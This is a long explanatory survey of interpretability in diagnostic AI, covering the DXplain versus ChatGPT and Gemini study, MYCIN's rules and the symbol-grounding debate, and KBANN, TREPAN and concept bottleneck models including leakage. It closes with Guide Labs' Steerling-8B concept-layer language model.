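Feldman, Hoffer and colleagues (2025) compared DXplain with ChatGPT version 4 and Gemini 1.5 in *Dedicated AI Expert System vs Generative AI With Large Language Model*. They ran both language models in March 2024. By then DXplain had more than 2,680 disease profiles and 6,100 findings.

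The 36 cases came from real patients at three academic medical centres. Tests, follow-up or autopsies had established the diagnoses, and the case writers had removed any information that made the answer obvious. As far as Feldman and colleagues could tell, nobody had published the cases, so the language models were unlikely to have been trained on them. DXplain's developers had not used the cases to build the program either.

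The language models received the text of each case, but DXplain accepts only findings from its own vocabulary. Three doctors therefore marked the findings in each case, and the researchers kept those that at least two had marked. Feldman and his colleague Edward Hoffer, who did not know the diagnoses, then translated these into DXplain's terms. They ran DXplain once with all the findings and once with only those that at least two doctors considered relevant. The doctors often disagreed about relevance. In a sample of the cases, half of the findings that any doctor considered relevant were considered relevant by only one.

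Each system produced 25 ranked diagnoses per case, first without laboratory results and then with them. A correct diagnosis in the top five earned 5 points, one in sixth to tenth place earned 4, and so on down to 1 point for places 21 to 25. The maximum total was 180 points. Each pair of figures in the table lists the one without laboratory results first.

| System | Correct diagnosis in the top 25 | Correct diagnosis in the top 5 | Points |
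|---|---|---|---|
| DXplain, all findings | 20 (56%), 26 (72%) | 10 (28%), 14 (39%) | 79, 105 |
| DXplain, relevant findings | 18 (50%), 23 (64%) | 10 (28%), 14 (39%) | 77, 95 |
| ChatGPT 4 | 15 (42%), 23 (64%) | 7 (19%), 13 (36%) | 63, 91 |
| Gemini 1.5 | 14 (39%), 21 (58%) | 10 (28%), 8 (22%) | 62, 85 |

DXplain had the highest totals, but none of the differences was statistically significant. With laboratory results, DXplain listed the correct diagnosis in 72% of the 36 cases (95% confidence interval about 56% to 84%) and ChatGPT in 64% (about 48% to 78%), a difference of only three cases. The study therefore gives little reason to think that DXplain was better than ChatGPT, but it shows that a program with hand-written profiles could still perform about as well as the language models of early 2024.

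The conditions may have favoured DXplain. Doctors had already picked out the findings, and its knowledge base happened to contain all 36 diagnoses. Asking ChatGPT for 25 diagnoses may also have affected how it ranked them. Feldman and colleagues cite another study of the same cases, in which ChatGPT 4 had the correct diagnosis in its top six 61% of the time, compared with 36% for its top five here.

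DXplain missed nine diagnoses in every version of the cases, and the researchers could identify reasons. One disease profile did not list an abnormal blood protein that the patient had. Another, for a tear in the wall of the aorta, counted three weeks of chest pain too heavily against the diagnosis. Developers can correct either error by editing an entry in the profile. Other misses were harder to fix because they came from a usually sensible practice: when a patient with a rare disease had only vague findings such as fever and anaemia, DXplain ranked common diseases first.

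### Newer language models

The scores of ChatGPT 4 and Gemini 1.5 are now out of date. In *Patient Register Does Not Alter Clinical AI Diagnosis*, Xia (2026) tested newer models on 400 real cases from a hospital in Shanghai. In Chinese, the leading diagnosis was correct in 98–99% of cases for GPT-6.2 Astra, about 98% for Claude Fable 5.2 and 97–98% for Gemini 4 Carbon. These cases were much easier than Feldman's because they covered 35 common conditions and the models were told which hospital department the patient had visited.

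Scores were lower in *Performance of Clinical AI System and Physicians and Frontier Language Models* (2026), which used 150 primary care cases. The first diagnosis matched the reference diagnosis in 79% of cases for Kimi, 74% for Opus, 71% for GPT and 67% for Gemini. Physicians scored 57%, although reviewers assessed their answers separately from the models'.

Language models do not necessarily share DXplain's weakness on rare diseases. In *Diagnostic Performance of Large Language Models for Orthopedic-Related Rare Diseases* (2026), ChatGPT-5.0, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro each correctly diagnosed 36 of 40 rare bone and joint diseases.

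The least favourable recent result for language models is on the task DXplain was built for, listing possible diagnoses before the answer is clear. Mass General Brigham, the hospital group that includes Massachusetts General, reported in 2026 that 21 language models all reached the correct final diagnosis more than 90% of the time when given full information, but consistently did poorly at listing possible diagnoses earlier on. According to Fierce Healthcare's *Gen AI chatbots continually struggle with differential diagnoses*, the researchers tested the models on 29 standardised cases during 2025, so the models were older than those in Xia's study. The researchers also judged the quality of the lists, while Feldman and colleagues checked only whether each list included the correct diagnosis.

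Current language models would probably beat DXplain's 72% on the 36 difficult cases, given how much they have improved since ChatGPT 4 scored 64%. But the newer studies used different patients and scoring, so their results can't confirm this.

### What each can show for its answer

A doctor can click on any disease in DXplain's list to see which of the patient's findings support it and which further findings would strengthen the case. DXplain also points out findings that would be unusual for that disease. The explanation may be incomplete, but what it includes is faithful because it comes from the same disease profile that the program used for the ranking.

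Such an explanation can still be medically wrong. In one of the 1982 cases, INTERNIST-1 attributed a patient's low potassium to a brain disorder caused by liver disease. Low potassium can help bring on that disorder, so the program should have looked for a separate cause of the low potassium. The disorder's profile did not distinguish causes from effects.

A language model can generate an explanation, in ordinary prose, of causes, the order of events, and why three weeks of chest pain is unusual for a torn aorta but does not rule one out. But the reasons it gives may not be the ones that produced the diagnosis. *Conditional Perplexity Scoring for Large Language Model−Generated Differential Diagnoses in Case Reports* (2026) warns that a model's answer may be fluent and convincing even when details of the case do not support the reasoning, or when misleading word associations have influenced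 the answer.

Studies of medical rationales often measure something other than faithfulness. *The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy* (2026), for example, examines how different explanation formats affect doctors' decisions in radiology. A rationale could help doctors reach the right diagnosis even if it inaccurately describes how the model reached it.

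A more direct test is to remove a finding that the rationale cites and see whether the diagnosis changes. In the glandular fever example, anyone can work out on paper that removing the enlarged spleen reduces the lead before the antibody test from 50 points to 20. With a language model, researchers have to run the case again, preferably several times, because its answers can vary. In Xia's study, GPT-6.2 Astra gave the same leading diagnosis in all three runs for 95% of cases, and Gemini 4 Carbon did so for 92%.

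Xia also changed how the patients described their symptoms while keeping the medical facts the same. Some versions were anxious, and others were very polite or in dialect. Each leading model's accuracy varied by less than three percentage points, which suggests that style had little influence on the diagnoses. This result does not show whether the reasons a model gave were the real basis for its diagnosis.

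### Combining the two

Feldman and colleagues proposed using both kinds of system together, partly because the systems missed different cases. When every version of each case is counted, DXplain listed the correct diagnosis for 27 of the 36 patients, and at least one of the language models listed it for six of the other nine. Together, the three systems listed it for 33 patients, although a doctor would have had to read much longer lists.

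The researchers suggested that a language model could reanalyze a case when given the diagnoses that only DXplain had listed. DXplain's developers could also prompt the model to justify a correct diagnosis that DXplain had missed, then use the answer to look for errors in the profiles. That might reduce the work of maintaining the profiles, but someone would still have to check the model's justification against the medical literature.

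Feldman and colleagues' most practical proposal was to have a language model read a patient's notes and translate the findings into DXplain's vocabulary, which the 2025 study had required people to do by hand. They thought this could be reliable, and Mass General Brigham described preliminary work on it. DXplain could then run in the background of a hospital's record system and alert the doctor to a disease nobody had considered. However, if the language model missed an enlarged spleen in the notes, DXplain would still explain its ranking accurately, but the ranking would be based on the wrong findings.

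## Whether a label makes a concept understandable

Doctors can read DXplain's explanations because people gave its findings and diseases ordinary medical names. The program would rank the diseases the same way if every name were gibberish. Drew McDermott, a computer scientist (not the John McDermott who wrote XCON), warned in 1976 that readable names could make a program seem to contain more than it does.

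### Wishful mnemonics

McDermott's paper *Artificial Intelligence Meets Natural Stupidity* made fun of mistakes that AI researchers kept making. According to a summary by the programmer Ireson-Paine, McDermott admitted to making them too. One of these mistakes was the "wishful mnemonic", a name that describes what the programmer hopes a piece of code will do instead of what it does.

*Why AI is Harder Than We Think* (Mitchell, 2021) quotes McDermott's main example, in which a researcher calls the main loop of a program UNDERSTAND. By choosing that name, the researcher assumes what they were supposed to show. McDermott advised calling the loop G0034 instead and seeing whether anybody, including the researcher, still believed that it carried out some part of understanding. McDermott also cited the General Problem Solver, an early program whose name was much grander than its abilities justified.

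Hopeful names do less harm in ordinary software. A programmer who calls a routine CALCULATE-TAX knows how to calculate tax and can check the results against the official tables. In 1976 nobody could say what a program had to do to understand something, so nobody could check a routine called UNDERSTAND in the same way.

McDermott applied the same test to semantic networks, which are diagrams of concepts joined by named relations. One such network might link HAPPINESS to STATE-OF-MIND with the relation IS-A. According to Eliezer Yudkowsky's essay *Truly Part of You*, McDermott suggested renaming STATE-OF-MIND as G1073, so that the network contained only IS-A(HAPPINESS, G1073), "which looks much more dubious". Yudkowsky then replaced all three names to get G1071(G1072, G1073), and nobody could tell whether this was about happiness, apples or hamburgers.

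Mitchell found that AI research was still full of wishful names in 2021, including a newer kind in which a test is named after the skill its designers hope to measure. High scores on such tests had led to headlines like "Computers are getting better than humans at reading". Language models have become much better at reading since then, but a test's name still isn't evidence of what the test measures.

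### Renaming a MYCIN rule

MYCIN's labels were less hopeful than UNDERSTAND. Most of them named findings, drugs and organisms, and doctors already agreed roughly on what those words meant. But the rules can go through the same test. Here are the three that led to question 23 about J. Smith, with a random token in place of each medical term and the third organism left out:

- Rule 543: IF G07 AND G15 AND G31, THEN G40 (0.4) or G52 (0.2).
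- Rule 395: IF NOT G26, THEN NOT G31 (1.0).
- Rule 343: IF NOT G88, THEN NOT G26 (1.0).

The consultation would go exactly as before. MYCIN would work backward from G31 to G26 and G88, ask about G88, and reject Rule 543 if the answer was no. The words "corticosteroids" and "immunosuppressed" therefore had no effect on its reasoning.

These three rules also fit a different subject. At a clinic in Norway, G88 could mean that the patient has been abroad, G26 that the patient has been to the tropics, and G31 that the patient has been to Colombia, which lies entirely within the tropics. Someone who hasn't been abroad can't have been to the tropics, and someone who hasn't been to the tropics can't have been to Colombia. Rule 543 could then mean that if a patient has a fever, has had no blood test and has been to Colombia, the cause may be malaria or dengue.

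A larger set of rules would fit fewer subjects. A doctor with all of MYCIN's rules, including the ages and laboratory values in them, could probably work out some of the tokens, since a rule that withholds G63 from children under eight might be about tetracycline. But the doctor would be using medical knowledge that the program didn't contain. Yudkowsky remarks that deleted names "don't grow back", and MYCIN had no means of restoring them.

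Labels did matter at the start and end of the consultation, because no doctor could answer the question "Is J. Smith a G88?" or choose a drug for G40. In between, MYCIN never asked about immunosuppression or corticosteroids, so the doctor would have seen those words only by typing WHY.

Even with its proper label, question 23 works only if the doctor means the same thing by "compromised host" as the person who wrote the rules. Suppose a patient takes corticosteroids for asthma, but the doctor is thinking of diseases like leukaemia and answers no. MYCIN then concludes with complete certainty that the patient has not received corticosteroids, and drops the rule that would have pointed to *E. coli*. The treatment may therefore miss *E. coli*, even though the program applied its rules correctly and can accurately explain every step.

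### Harnad's dictionary

MYCIN relied on a doctor to connect its words with the patient. In *The Symbol Grounding Problem* (1990), the psychologist Stevan Harnad argued that all purely symbolic programs depend on people in this way. Such programs handle symbols by their shapes alone, so any meaning the symbols have is "parasitic" on the meanings in our heads, as with the words in a book. Harnad asked how symbols could have a meaning for the system itself.

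Harnad compared the problem to learning Chinese from a dictionary written entirely in Chinese. The learner looks up an unfamiliar word, finds it defined by other unfamiliar words, and never reaches one they understand. People who decipher ancient languages manage something close to this because they already know another language and a good deal about the world. A program with only symbols is more like someone trying to learn a first language from the dictionary.

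Defenders of symbolic AI replied that the symbols would get their meaning once somebody connected the program to the world in the right way. Harnad thought that making this connection was nearly the whole problem. To call a horse a horse, a system has to pick out what horses have in common, from every angle and at every distance, and what separates them from mules and donkeys. He proposed building the system from the bottom up:

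1. The system forms copies of what its senses receive, such as the shapes that horses cast on the retina. It can compare these copies and judge how alike two animals look.
2. It learns a detector that keeps only the details that reliably distinguish horses from everything it might confuse with them.
3. It attaches the name "horse" to whatever the detector picks out.
4. It combines names that already have such detectors. Someone who can recognise horses and stripes can learn from a description alone that a zebra is a horse with stripes, and then recognise the first zebra they see.

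Harnad thought neural networks were a natural way to learn the detectors. In his scheme, the detector does the recognizing and the label comes afterwards.

The computer scientist William Rapaport disagreed that symbols need anything outside the system in *How Helen Keller used syntactic semantics to escape from a Chinese Room* (2007). He pointed out that people have no direct access to the world either, because everything we see or hear reaches us as neurons firing, and our thoughts about it are neurons firing too. Once a system has internal stand-ins for both objects and words, the link between a word and its object is a relation inside the system. Rapaport argued that enough of these relations can add up to understanding.

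Harnad and Rapaport were arguing about whether a machine can understand, not whether people can understand the machine. A horse detector can work perfectly without a label. Rapaport's program stored the fact that humans are mammals as links among nodes called m1, m2 and m3. Users could name the links freely, and Rapaport noted that a well-chosen name often helped them remember what it stood for. On both men's accounts, a HAPPINESS node with a single link has hardly any meaning for the system, even if the word means a lot to a reader.

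### A node marked "tree"

In 2022, AI safety researchers debated online whether the renaming test removes the advantage that rules and diagrams seem to have over neural networks. Their example was a small belief network, the kind of diagram that Heckerman and Shortliffe had recommended in place of certainty factors. In this network, the season affects both rain and the use of a garden sprinkler, either of which can wet the pavement, and wet pavement is slippery. The diagram looks easy to understand, but its calculations would be the same if the words were random strings.

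In this argument, interpreting a system means finding out what its internal parts correspond to in the world. Researchers can learn what a neuron represents by testing it on many photographs and finding that it responds reliably to trees and to nothing else. A node that a programmer has labelled "tree" needs the same tests, because the label alone doesn't show what the node represents. On this view, unlabelled networks even have an advantage, because they have no labels that people could mistake for explanations.

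One reply was that a diagram that needs five unlabelled parts to do a job is easier to interpret than a neural network that needs 5,000. The researcher who made this point thought that having fewer parts would stop helping at the scale of general intelligence. A model of the whole world would have to cover the usual colour of tyres, the rules of polite dress and which inequality to try on a mathematical problem. It might have a trillion parts where a neural network had a quadrillion. People could read neither, and they wouldn't have had time to label the parts.

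Other participants thought this too pessimistic. Game engines, the software Pixar uses to simulate light, and epidemic simulators are large models of some part of the world. No single person understands the whole of such a program, but the teams that wrote it can still locate and understand the parts they need. XCON supports both sides, because Digital's staff kept its thousands of rules working for years, but only after dividing the product knowledge among specialists. However, people designed all of these programs by hand, and the 2022 dispute was mainly about systems that learn.

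Another reply was that labels in hand-built programs are informative because the author has tied each one to a source. "Season" comes from a calendar, and "sprinkler" comes from a sensor on the valve. If the sensor breaks, an engineer can predict which conclusions will be wrong. A trained network may learn to disregard the sensor when other evidence suggests that the sprinkler is off. That may make its answers more accurate, but the engineer can no longer be sure what the part once called "sprinkler" represents.

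A program may not use a label the way its author intended. Many software bugs arise because a variable no longer holds what its name suggests, and Clancey found that the meaning of "significant" organism in MYCIN had drifted in the same way. When the program is a list of rules, though, someone can fix this by searching for every use of the word and correcting them one at a time.

The participants also disagreed about a tree detector that only looks for green pixels. Some found it easy to interpret, since anyone who reads the code can predict that it will fail in an autumn wood. Others said it was not interpretable as a tree detector, because it doesn't detect trees. Both groups agreed about what the code does, but the first was asking whether a person could follow the mechanism, and the second whether the label was true.

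Some researchers put their hopes in programs that learn other programs. In 2015 Brenden Lake, Ruslan Salakhutdinov and Joshua Tenenbaum built a system that learned to write characters from many alphabets. It represented each character as a short program for drawing strokes and joining them. The designers had chosen strokes and joins as the building blocks, so people could tell what the parts of a learned program were for, which they can't do with learned weights. Language models can also suggest variable names for code whose original names have been lost. These names are guesses about what the variables do, so McDermott's warning about names that sound right applies to them.

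### Three questions about a label

Much of the disagreement comes from treating three separate questions as one:

- Does the label match what the concept responds to?
- Does the label match how the system uses the concept?
- Can a person follow the whole system?

To find out what a concept responds to, researchers have to show the system many cases and record both its misses and its false alarms. Suppose a part labelled "tree" is active for 95 of 100 photographs with trees and only 5 of 100 without. If all the photographs show summer scenes, the part may just be detecting green. Researchers can check this with photographs of trees without green leaves and of other green things. If the part is active for only 20 of 100 autumn woods but for 80 of 100 lawns and green cars, the label is wrong. Researchers test labels for the features of language models in a similar way. In MYCIN, where doctors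 type the answers, the equivalent is to give several doctors the same patients and see whether they agree about who is a compromised host.

A concept can have an accurate label and still play a different part in the reasoning from the one the label suggests. In MYCIN's rule about alcoholics, for example, "age" was an accurate label, but the age condition was not medical evidence. With written rules, people can find out how a concept is used by reading every rule that mentions it. With a neural network, they have to change the concept's activation, keep the input the same, and see which answers change. A part of the network that responds perfectly to trees may have no effect on any answer. The experiment can also miss a real effect if the concept is spread over many units and the researchers change only one.

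Watching a system's behaviour from outside is not enough to show how it uses a concept. Harnad's example is a thermostat that turns the furnace on below 70 degrees. We can describe it as following a rule, but nobody has written that rule anywhere inside it. A label can likewise summarise a network's behaviour well without referring to any part of the network that produces it.

Correct labels for every part would still not show that a person can follow the whole system. The professors in Project Halo could read each of Cyc's steps but struggled with the length of its explanations. Researchers would need to test whether people can predict the system's answer to a new case before it runs, or find a mistake that someone has planted in it. Repeating the test with systems of ten, a thousand and a hundred thousand parts would show how quickly this ability declines with size, which both sides in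 2022 could only guess.

The same experiment could measure how much the labels contribute. One group of doctors would get MYCIN's rules with the medical words, and another would get them with random tokens and a key to the questions and answers. If the doctors with the words made better predictions, the labels would be helping them. If they were only more confident, McDermott's complaint would apply to MYCIN as well. The result would probably depend on the case, because the words would make the rules easier to follow but would also remind doctors of facts that MYCIN lacked, such as that *E. coli* is a bacterium. The doctors would make wrong predictions in cases where those facts affected the answer.

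## Networks trained to use named concepts: KBANN and concept bottleneck models

People usually label a network's concepts after training, and the labels are guesses. Some researchers instead choose named concepts first, assign each one to a unit in the network, and then train the network. They aim to combine the readable rules of an expert system with a network's ability to learn from examples. But training can change what a unit responds to while its label stays the same.

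### Turning expert rules into a network

In *Extracting Refined Rules from Knowledge-Based Neural Networks*, Towell and Shavlik (1993) started from rules that experts had written. Their program, KBANN, turned the rules into a neural network, which they trained on examples and then translated back into improved rules.

One of their tasks was to recognise promoters, short stretches of DNA where a protein attaches to start reading a gene. DNA is a string of the chemical letters A, G, T and C. According to rules from the biological literature, a promoter needs particular letters in two regions, about 35 and 10 places before the gene's starting point, and the right "conformation", or twist. One rule for the first region required the letters CTTGAC, beginning 37 places before the start.

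KBANN created a unit for each conclusion in the rules, such as "minus 35" for the first region, and gave large weights to the links from that conclusion's conditions. It also added links with very small weights to other inputs, so that the network could learn to use letters the experts had left out.

The original rules were much too strict. The data contained 53 promoters and 53 other sequences, and the rules rejected all 106, so they were right half the time. In the region 10 places before the gene, three important letters each appear in about 85% of promoters. If they vary independently, a rule that requires all three misses about 39% of promoters.

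### Reading a rule back out

Towell and Shavlik extracted rules from the trained network by looking for conditions of the form "at least M of these N". They assumed every unit was either almost fully active or almost inactive, so a link passed on either its whole weight or nothing.

In one of their examples, a unit has seven inputs. Three of the links have weights averaging 6.1, and the other four have weights averaging 1.1. Suppose the unit becomes active when its total exceeds 11. The method then works as follows:

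1. It puts links with similar weights into groups and gives every link its group's average weight.
2. It removes groups that can't affect the result. With one heavy input active, all four light ones bring the total to only 6.1 + 4 × 1.1 = 10.5. With two heavy inputs active, the total is already 12.2. The light inputs never matter, so they go.
3. It retrains the thresholds while keeping the weights fixed, in case the averaging has changed some answers. Here it hasn't.
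4. It writes the rule: IF at least 2 of the 3 remaining inputs are active, THEN the unit is active.

One of the rules from the promoter network replaced the strict requirement for CTTGAC. It asked for at least three of the following five letters:

- C at 37 places before the gene
- T at 35
- G at 34
- A at 33
- C at 32

A sequence with the first three letters now passed even if the last two were wrong. Expressing the same rule without counting would take ten ordinary rules, one for each way of choosing three letters from five. Towell and Shavlik thought counting suited the biology, because a protein can attach to DNA once enough chemical bonds form, regardless of which ones.

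The new rules kept the old labels. Keeping them was justified only if the units still stood for the same things after training, and Towell and Shavlik found that the meanings were usually quite stable. The labels also made the output much shorter. In 1988, Saito and Nakano had extracted rules from a network that was not built from expert rules. Its inner units had no names, so their rules had to connect inputs directly to outputs, and just one of the 23 outputs produced more than 400 rules.

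Training could also create concepts that the experts had not supplied. In *Constructive Induction in Knowledge-Based Neural Networks*, Towell, Craven and Shavlik (1991) extracted rules describing these concepts, but a person still had to work out what to name each one.

### How good the refined rules were

For promoters, nine rules replaced a network of about 3,000 links, though some of the rules were hard to read. One added 3.8 for each match with one pattern and 3.0 for each match with a second, subtracted 3.0 for each match with a third, and required a total above 10. Towell and Shavlik called the rules "somewhat murky". None of the rules used conformation, because the network had learned to ignore it. This suggested that letters outside the two main regions mattered less than the original theory implied.

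The refined rules were about as accurate as the network on promoter data held back from training, and significantly more accurate than rules from the other methods tested, including one that edited the experts' rules directly. A second task was to find the places where cells cut unneeded pieces out of a gene's sequence. The refined rules again matched the network on this task, but two programs that learned rules without a network did equally well.

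Towell and Shavlik also measured fidelity, the share of cases on which the extracted rules and the network give the same answer. On the training examples, fidelity was 99% for promoters and 93% for the second task. When the network was wrong, however, the rules gave the same answer only 10% and 31% of the time. These last two figures come from few cases, because the network made few mistakes on the training examples. Still, anyone who read the rules to find the network's errors would have missed most of them.

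Starting a network from incorrect expert rules could be worse than starting it from none. Towell and Shavlik used an artificial task in which a network had to classify 432 figures by features such as head shape and jacket colour. They built networks from 15 slightly wrong versions of the correct rule, and in seven cases the network could not learn its training examples. An ordinary network that started from random weights reliably learned the whole task from 47% of the figures.

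### TREPAN and the limits of fidelity

Towell and Shavlik's method uses a network's weights. *Layerwise Knowledge Extraction from Deep Convolutional Networks* (2020) calls such methods decompositional and contrasts them with pedagogical methods, which use only the network's behaviour. TREPAN, which Craven and Shavlik presented in *Extracting Tree-Structured Representations of Trained Networks* (1995), is a pedagogical method designed to work with almost any network, including large ones not built from rules.

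TREPAN sends inputs to the network, records the outputs and builds a decision tree that reproduces them. A decision tree is a series of questions in which each answer leads either to another question or to a conclusion. Craven and Shavlik reported that their trees were accurate and easy to understand, and that they closely matched the networks' outputs.

Fidelity differs from accuracy. If a network is right in 90 of 100 yes-or-no cases and a tree agrees with it in 95, the tree may be right in anywhere from 85 to 95. High fidelity can also be easy to achieve. If the network classifies 95 of 100 patients as healthy, a tree that classifies everyone as healthy has a fidelity of 95%, but a doctor can't learn from it how the network identifies the sick ones.

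The tree could agree with the network on every test case and still not be a faithful explanation, because the network may reach the same answers in a different way. TREPAN's questions are also limited to the network's inputs, which make sense to a reader if they are age and blood pressure, but not if they are the brightness of single pixels.

### Concept bottleneck models

A concept bottleneck model is a neural network that computes its answer from named concepts. The first layers process the input, the next layer has one unit for each named concept, and the last part uses only those units to produce the answer (Lee, Lanza and Wermter, 2023, *From Neural Activations to Concepts*).

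Each training example needs the right answer and a label for every concept. Training reduces a total error, or loss:

```
L = E(ŷ, y) + λ · [ E(ĉ₁, c₁) + E(ĉ₂, c₂) + … + E(ĉₙ, cₙ) ]
```

Here y is the correct answer, ŷ is the model's answer, c₁ to cₙ are the correct concept labels, and ĉ₁ to ĉₙ are the model's scores for them. E measures the error, usually as minus the logarithm of the probability the model gave to the correct answer or label. λ sets how much errors on the concepts count relative to errors on the answer.

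Suppose a model has to tell barn swallows from bluebirds using two concepts, "blue wings" and "forked tail". A photograph shows a swallow, which has both, but the model scores the wings at 0.9 and the tail at only 0.2. With these invented weights, the last layer computes:

- Barn swallow: 2 × 0.9 + 3 × 0.2 = 2.4
- Bluebird: 3 × 0.9 − 1 × 0.2 = 2.5

The model narrowly chooses the bluebird and gives the swallow a probability of about 47%. With λ set to 1, the loss is 0.74 for the answer, 0.11 for the wings and 1.61 for the tail, or 2.46 in total. Most of the loss comes from the tail, so training mainly improves the tail detector.

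A person can also correct the model while using it. Someone who sees the forked tail can change the score for that concept from 0.2 to 1. The swallow's total then rises to 4.8, the bluebird's falls to 1.7, and the model correctly answers "swallow". This resembles correcting a fact that a doctor has typed into MYCIN, except that here the fact came from the network.

Pang Wei Koh and colleagues introduced these models in *Concept Bottleneck Models* (2020). They tested the models on photographs of birds, with concepts such as wing colour, and on X-rays of knees, with concepts such as bone spurs. The models were nearly as accurate as ordinary networks on birds and about equally accurate on knees. Replacing some concept scores with the correct values, as an expert might, improved the answers considerably. Real experts make mistakes and disagree, so the gain in a clinic would probably be smaller.

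The main burden is labelling, because somebody has to mark every concept in every training image. This is a new form of the knowledge acquisition bottleneck. Lee and colleagues describe later methods that take the list of concepts from a database, a set of 20,000 common English words, or a language model. A second network then scores how well each concept fits each image. This saves a great deal of work, but the quality of the labels depends on the second network.

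### Adding names to a finished network

Another approach leaves the original network unchanged. In *Aligning Artificial Neural Networks and Ontologies towards Explainable AI* (2021), de Sousa Ribeiro and Leite trained three networks to recognise different types of train in simple drawings. Each network was about 99% accurate. They then trained small classifiers to detect named concepts, such as "freight train", from the networks' activations, using about 1,000 labelled drawings for each concept.

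An ontology connected these concepts with logical rules. One rule defined a long freight train as a train that is both long and a freight train, and another classified every long freight train as "type B". If the classifiers detected that a train was long and that it was a freight train, a reasoning program could justify the answer "type B" step by step.

The classifiers worked best for concepts relevant to a network's task. None of the three networks' tasks depended on whether a wagon had an open roof, and the classifiers could not reliably detect this concept in any of the networks. But a classifier could detect "long train" in a network that did not need the concept, probably because most trains of the type that network recognised were long. Finding a concept in the activations therefore does not prove that the network uses it. De Sousa Ribeiro and Leite acknowledged that a justification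 might be plausible without literally describing how the network reached its answer. In a concept bottleneck model, the answer does depend on the concept scores, so the uncertainty is about what the scores mean.

### When a concept score contains something else

A concept score is usually a number between 0 and 1, so it can hold more information than a yes or no. Leakage occurs when the network uses this extra capacity to pass on information that the concept's label does not include.

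Suppose the bird model also has to recognise terns, which have forked tails too. Training might produce a "forked tail" score of 0.90 for swallows and 0.99 for terns. Both count as a confident yes, so the concept error stays small. But if the last layer gives the score a weight of 50 in favour of terns, the gap of 0.09 becomes 4.5 points, enough to separate the two birds. The score now contains information about the species as well as the tail.

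Leakage can also make an accurate correction harmful. If a person sets the score for "forked tail" to exactly 1 to confirm that the swallow has one, the model may classify the bird as a tern.

Mahinpei and colleagues demonstrated leakage in *Promises and Pitfalls of Black-Box Concept Learning Models* (2021). In one experiment, a model classified handwritten digits as odd or even using only two concepts, whether the digit was a 4 and whether it was a 5. For any other digit, both answers are no, whether the digit is odd or even. The model still did better than chance on those digits, so its concept scores must have contained extra information.

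Guide Labs, a company that builds language models around named concepts, gives a more worrying example in *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* (2026). A concept labelled "sports" might also contain information about gender. A reader could then know exactly how much the concept had affected an answer without knowing that gender had played a part.

Researchers have tried several remedies:

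- **Rounding.** If the model rounds every score to 0 or 1, the decimals can't contain hidden information. But if no concept on the list separates swallows from terns, the model can no longer tell them apart.
- **Separate training.** Koh and colleagues also trained the last part on the correct concept labels instead of the network's scores, so it never learned to use hidden information. When the model is in use, though, the last part receives imperfect scores that it has not been trained to handle. On the bird photographs, this version was less accurate than one trained all together.
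- **A side channel.** Designers can add unlabelled units for whatever the named concepts leave out. This recovers accuracy and reduces the pressure to hide information in the named scores, but part of each answer then bypasses the names.

### Five concepts per prediction

If a list of concepts leaves out something the task needs, the model either loses accuracy or gets the information some other way. MIT's *Improving AI models' ability to explain their predictions* (2026) describes a way to get a better list from a network that has already learned the task. Antonio De Santis and colleagues used a sparse autoencoder, a second network that finds recurring patterns in activations, to extract concepts from a trained image model. A language model that can process images described each concept in plain words and marked which training images contained it. The researchers then trained a concept layer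 on these labels and inserted it into the original model.

The researchers limited the model to five concepts per prediction, which keeps explanations short and leaves less room for unwanted information. In tests on bird species and skin lesions, the method was more accurate than the best earlier concept bottleneck models but less accurate than ordinary networks. Leakage remains unsolved, since even five scores can contain information beyond the concepts they are labeled with. The researchers are considering additional concept layers to block it.

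### A language model with 33,000 named concepts

Language models need far more concepts than bird classifiers do, because they write about almost everything. In *Steerling-8B* (2026), Guide Labs announced a language model with 8 billion parameters, the numbers that training adjusts. The company trained it on 1.35 trillion pieces of text, with about 33,000 named concepts and about 100,000 more that the model formed without labels.

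There was too much text to label by hand, so Guide Labs had a language model tag millions of passages, merged the tags into 33,732 labels, and trained a smaller model to apply them to about 11 billion passages. To check the labels, people read lists of words typical of each concept and judged about 17% of the lists incoherent. In a second test, they rated how well different names fitted the lists, without knowing where the names came from. The automatic labels scored 3.98 out of 5 on average, compared with 3.50 for names that other people had written. This test covered only 34 concepts, and it compared the labels with words in the training text, not with what the finished model does.

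The concept layer comes after nearly all of the model's other calculations. It splits the activations into three parts: a weighted sum of the named concepts, a weighted sum of the unlabelled ones, and a remainder. The score of each possible next piece of text is the sum of the three parts' contributions, so it is possible to calculate exactly how much each concept added.

At the February 2026 release, named and unlabelled concepts together accounted for over 84% of these contributions. Guide Labs' later report gives 87.6%, so about 12% still bypassed both.

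The share that bypasses the named concepts is larger, but it can't be worked out from the published percentage, which counts named and unlabelled concepts together. If the named concepts contribute 4 points to a word's score, the unlabelled ones 3 and the remainder 1, the concept share is 7 out of 8, or 87.5%. It would be the same if the named concepts contributed 1 point and the unlabelled ones 6. Guide Labs also trained the unlabelled concepts to reproduce whatever the named ones left out, so they serve partly as a side channel.

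People can recognise some of the unlabelled concepts afterwards. Guide Labs' *Discovering Human-understandable Concepts in Steerling-8B* (2026) describes one for British spelling, one for "you" in six languages and one for typing errors. Researchers have to find and check names for these concepts, just as they do with an ordinary network.

### The price of the concept layer

In *Scaling Interpretable Language Models to 8 Billion Parameters*, Ismail, Nguyen and Adebayo (2025) used an earlier version of the design that had no remainder, so every prediction went through named or unlabelled concepts. They found that as models grew, those with the concept layer improved at nearly the same rate as those without it, and they described the layer's effect as a small, fixed loss in performance.

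Guide Labs later tested the remainder by training two smaller models, one with it and one without. The model with the remainder scored 36% on a test of choosing sensible endings for short passages, and the model without it scored about 31%, so the company kept the remainder. But removing it from the finished Steerling-8B had only a small effect on several tests, so it may matter more during training than afterwards.

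Steerling-8B averaged 51.6% on seven benchmarks. Meta's LLaMA2 7B scored 48.2%, LLaMA3 8B scored 60.0%, and OLMo 2 7B, an openly documented research model, scored 67.3%. All three used at least twice as much computing power in training, so these scores do not isolate the concept layer's effect on performance. Steerling-8B solved only 44% of a set of primary-school maths problems. The leading models of 2026 are far more capable, and nobody has yet shown that the design works at their level.

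### Topics and reasons

A reader in an online discussion, also titled *Steerling-8B*, objected that training a model to look interpretable might produce labels that have no real effect on its decisions. The design partly addresses this objection, because the concept contributions are terms in the sum that produces each word, and changing one changes the scores. But leakage is still possible, and the sum doesn't show how the earlier layers computed the concepts.

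In one of Guide Labs' examples, a user asked whether to put all their savings into one stock, and the model advised against it. The concepts it listed for part of the answer included "Risk and Danger", "Investing and Capital Markets" and "Second-Person Address". These describe the subject and style of the advice but not the reason for it, which is that one company's failure could wipe out all the savings. MYCIN's rules, by contrast, connected conditions to a conclusion. Guide Labs does not claim that people can understand the whole model.

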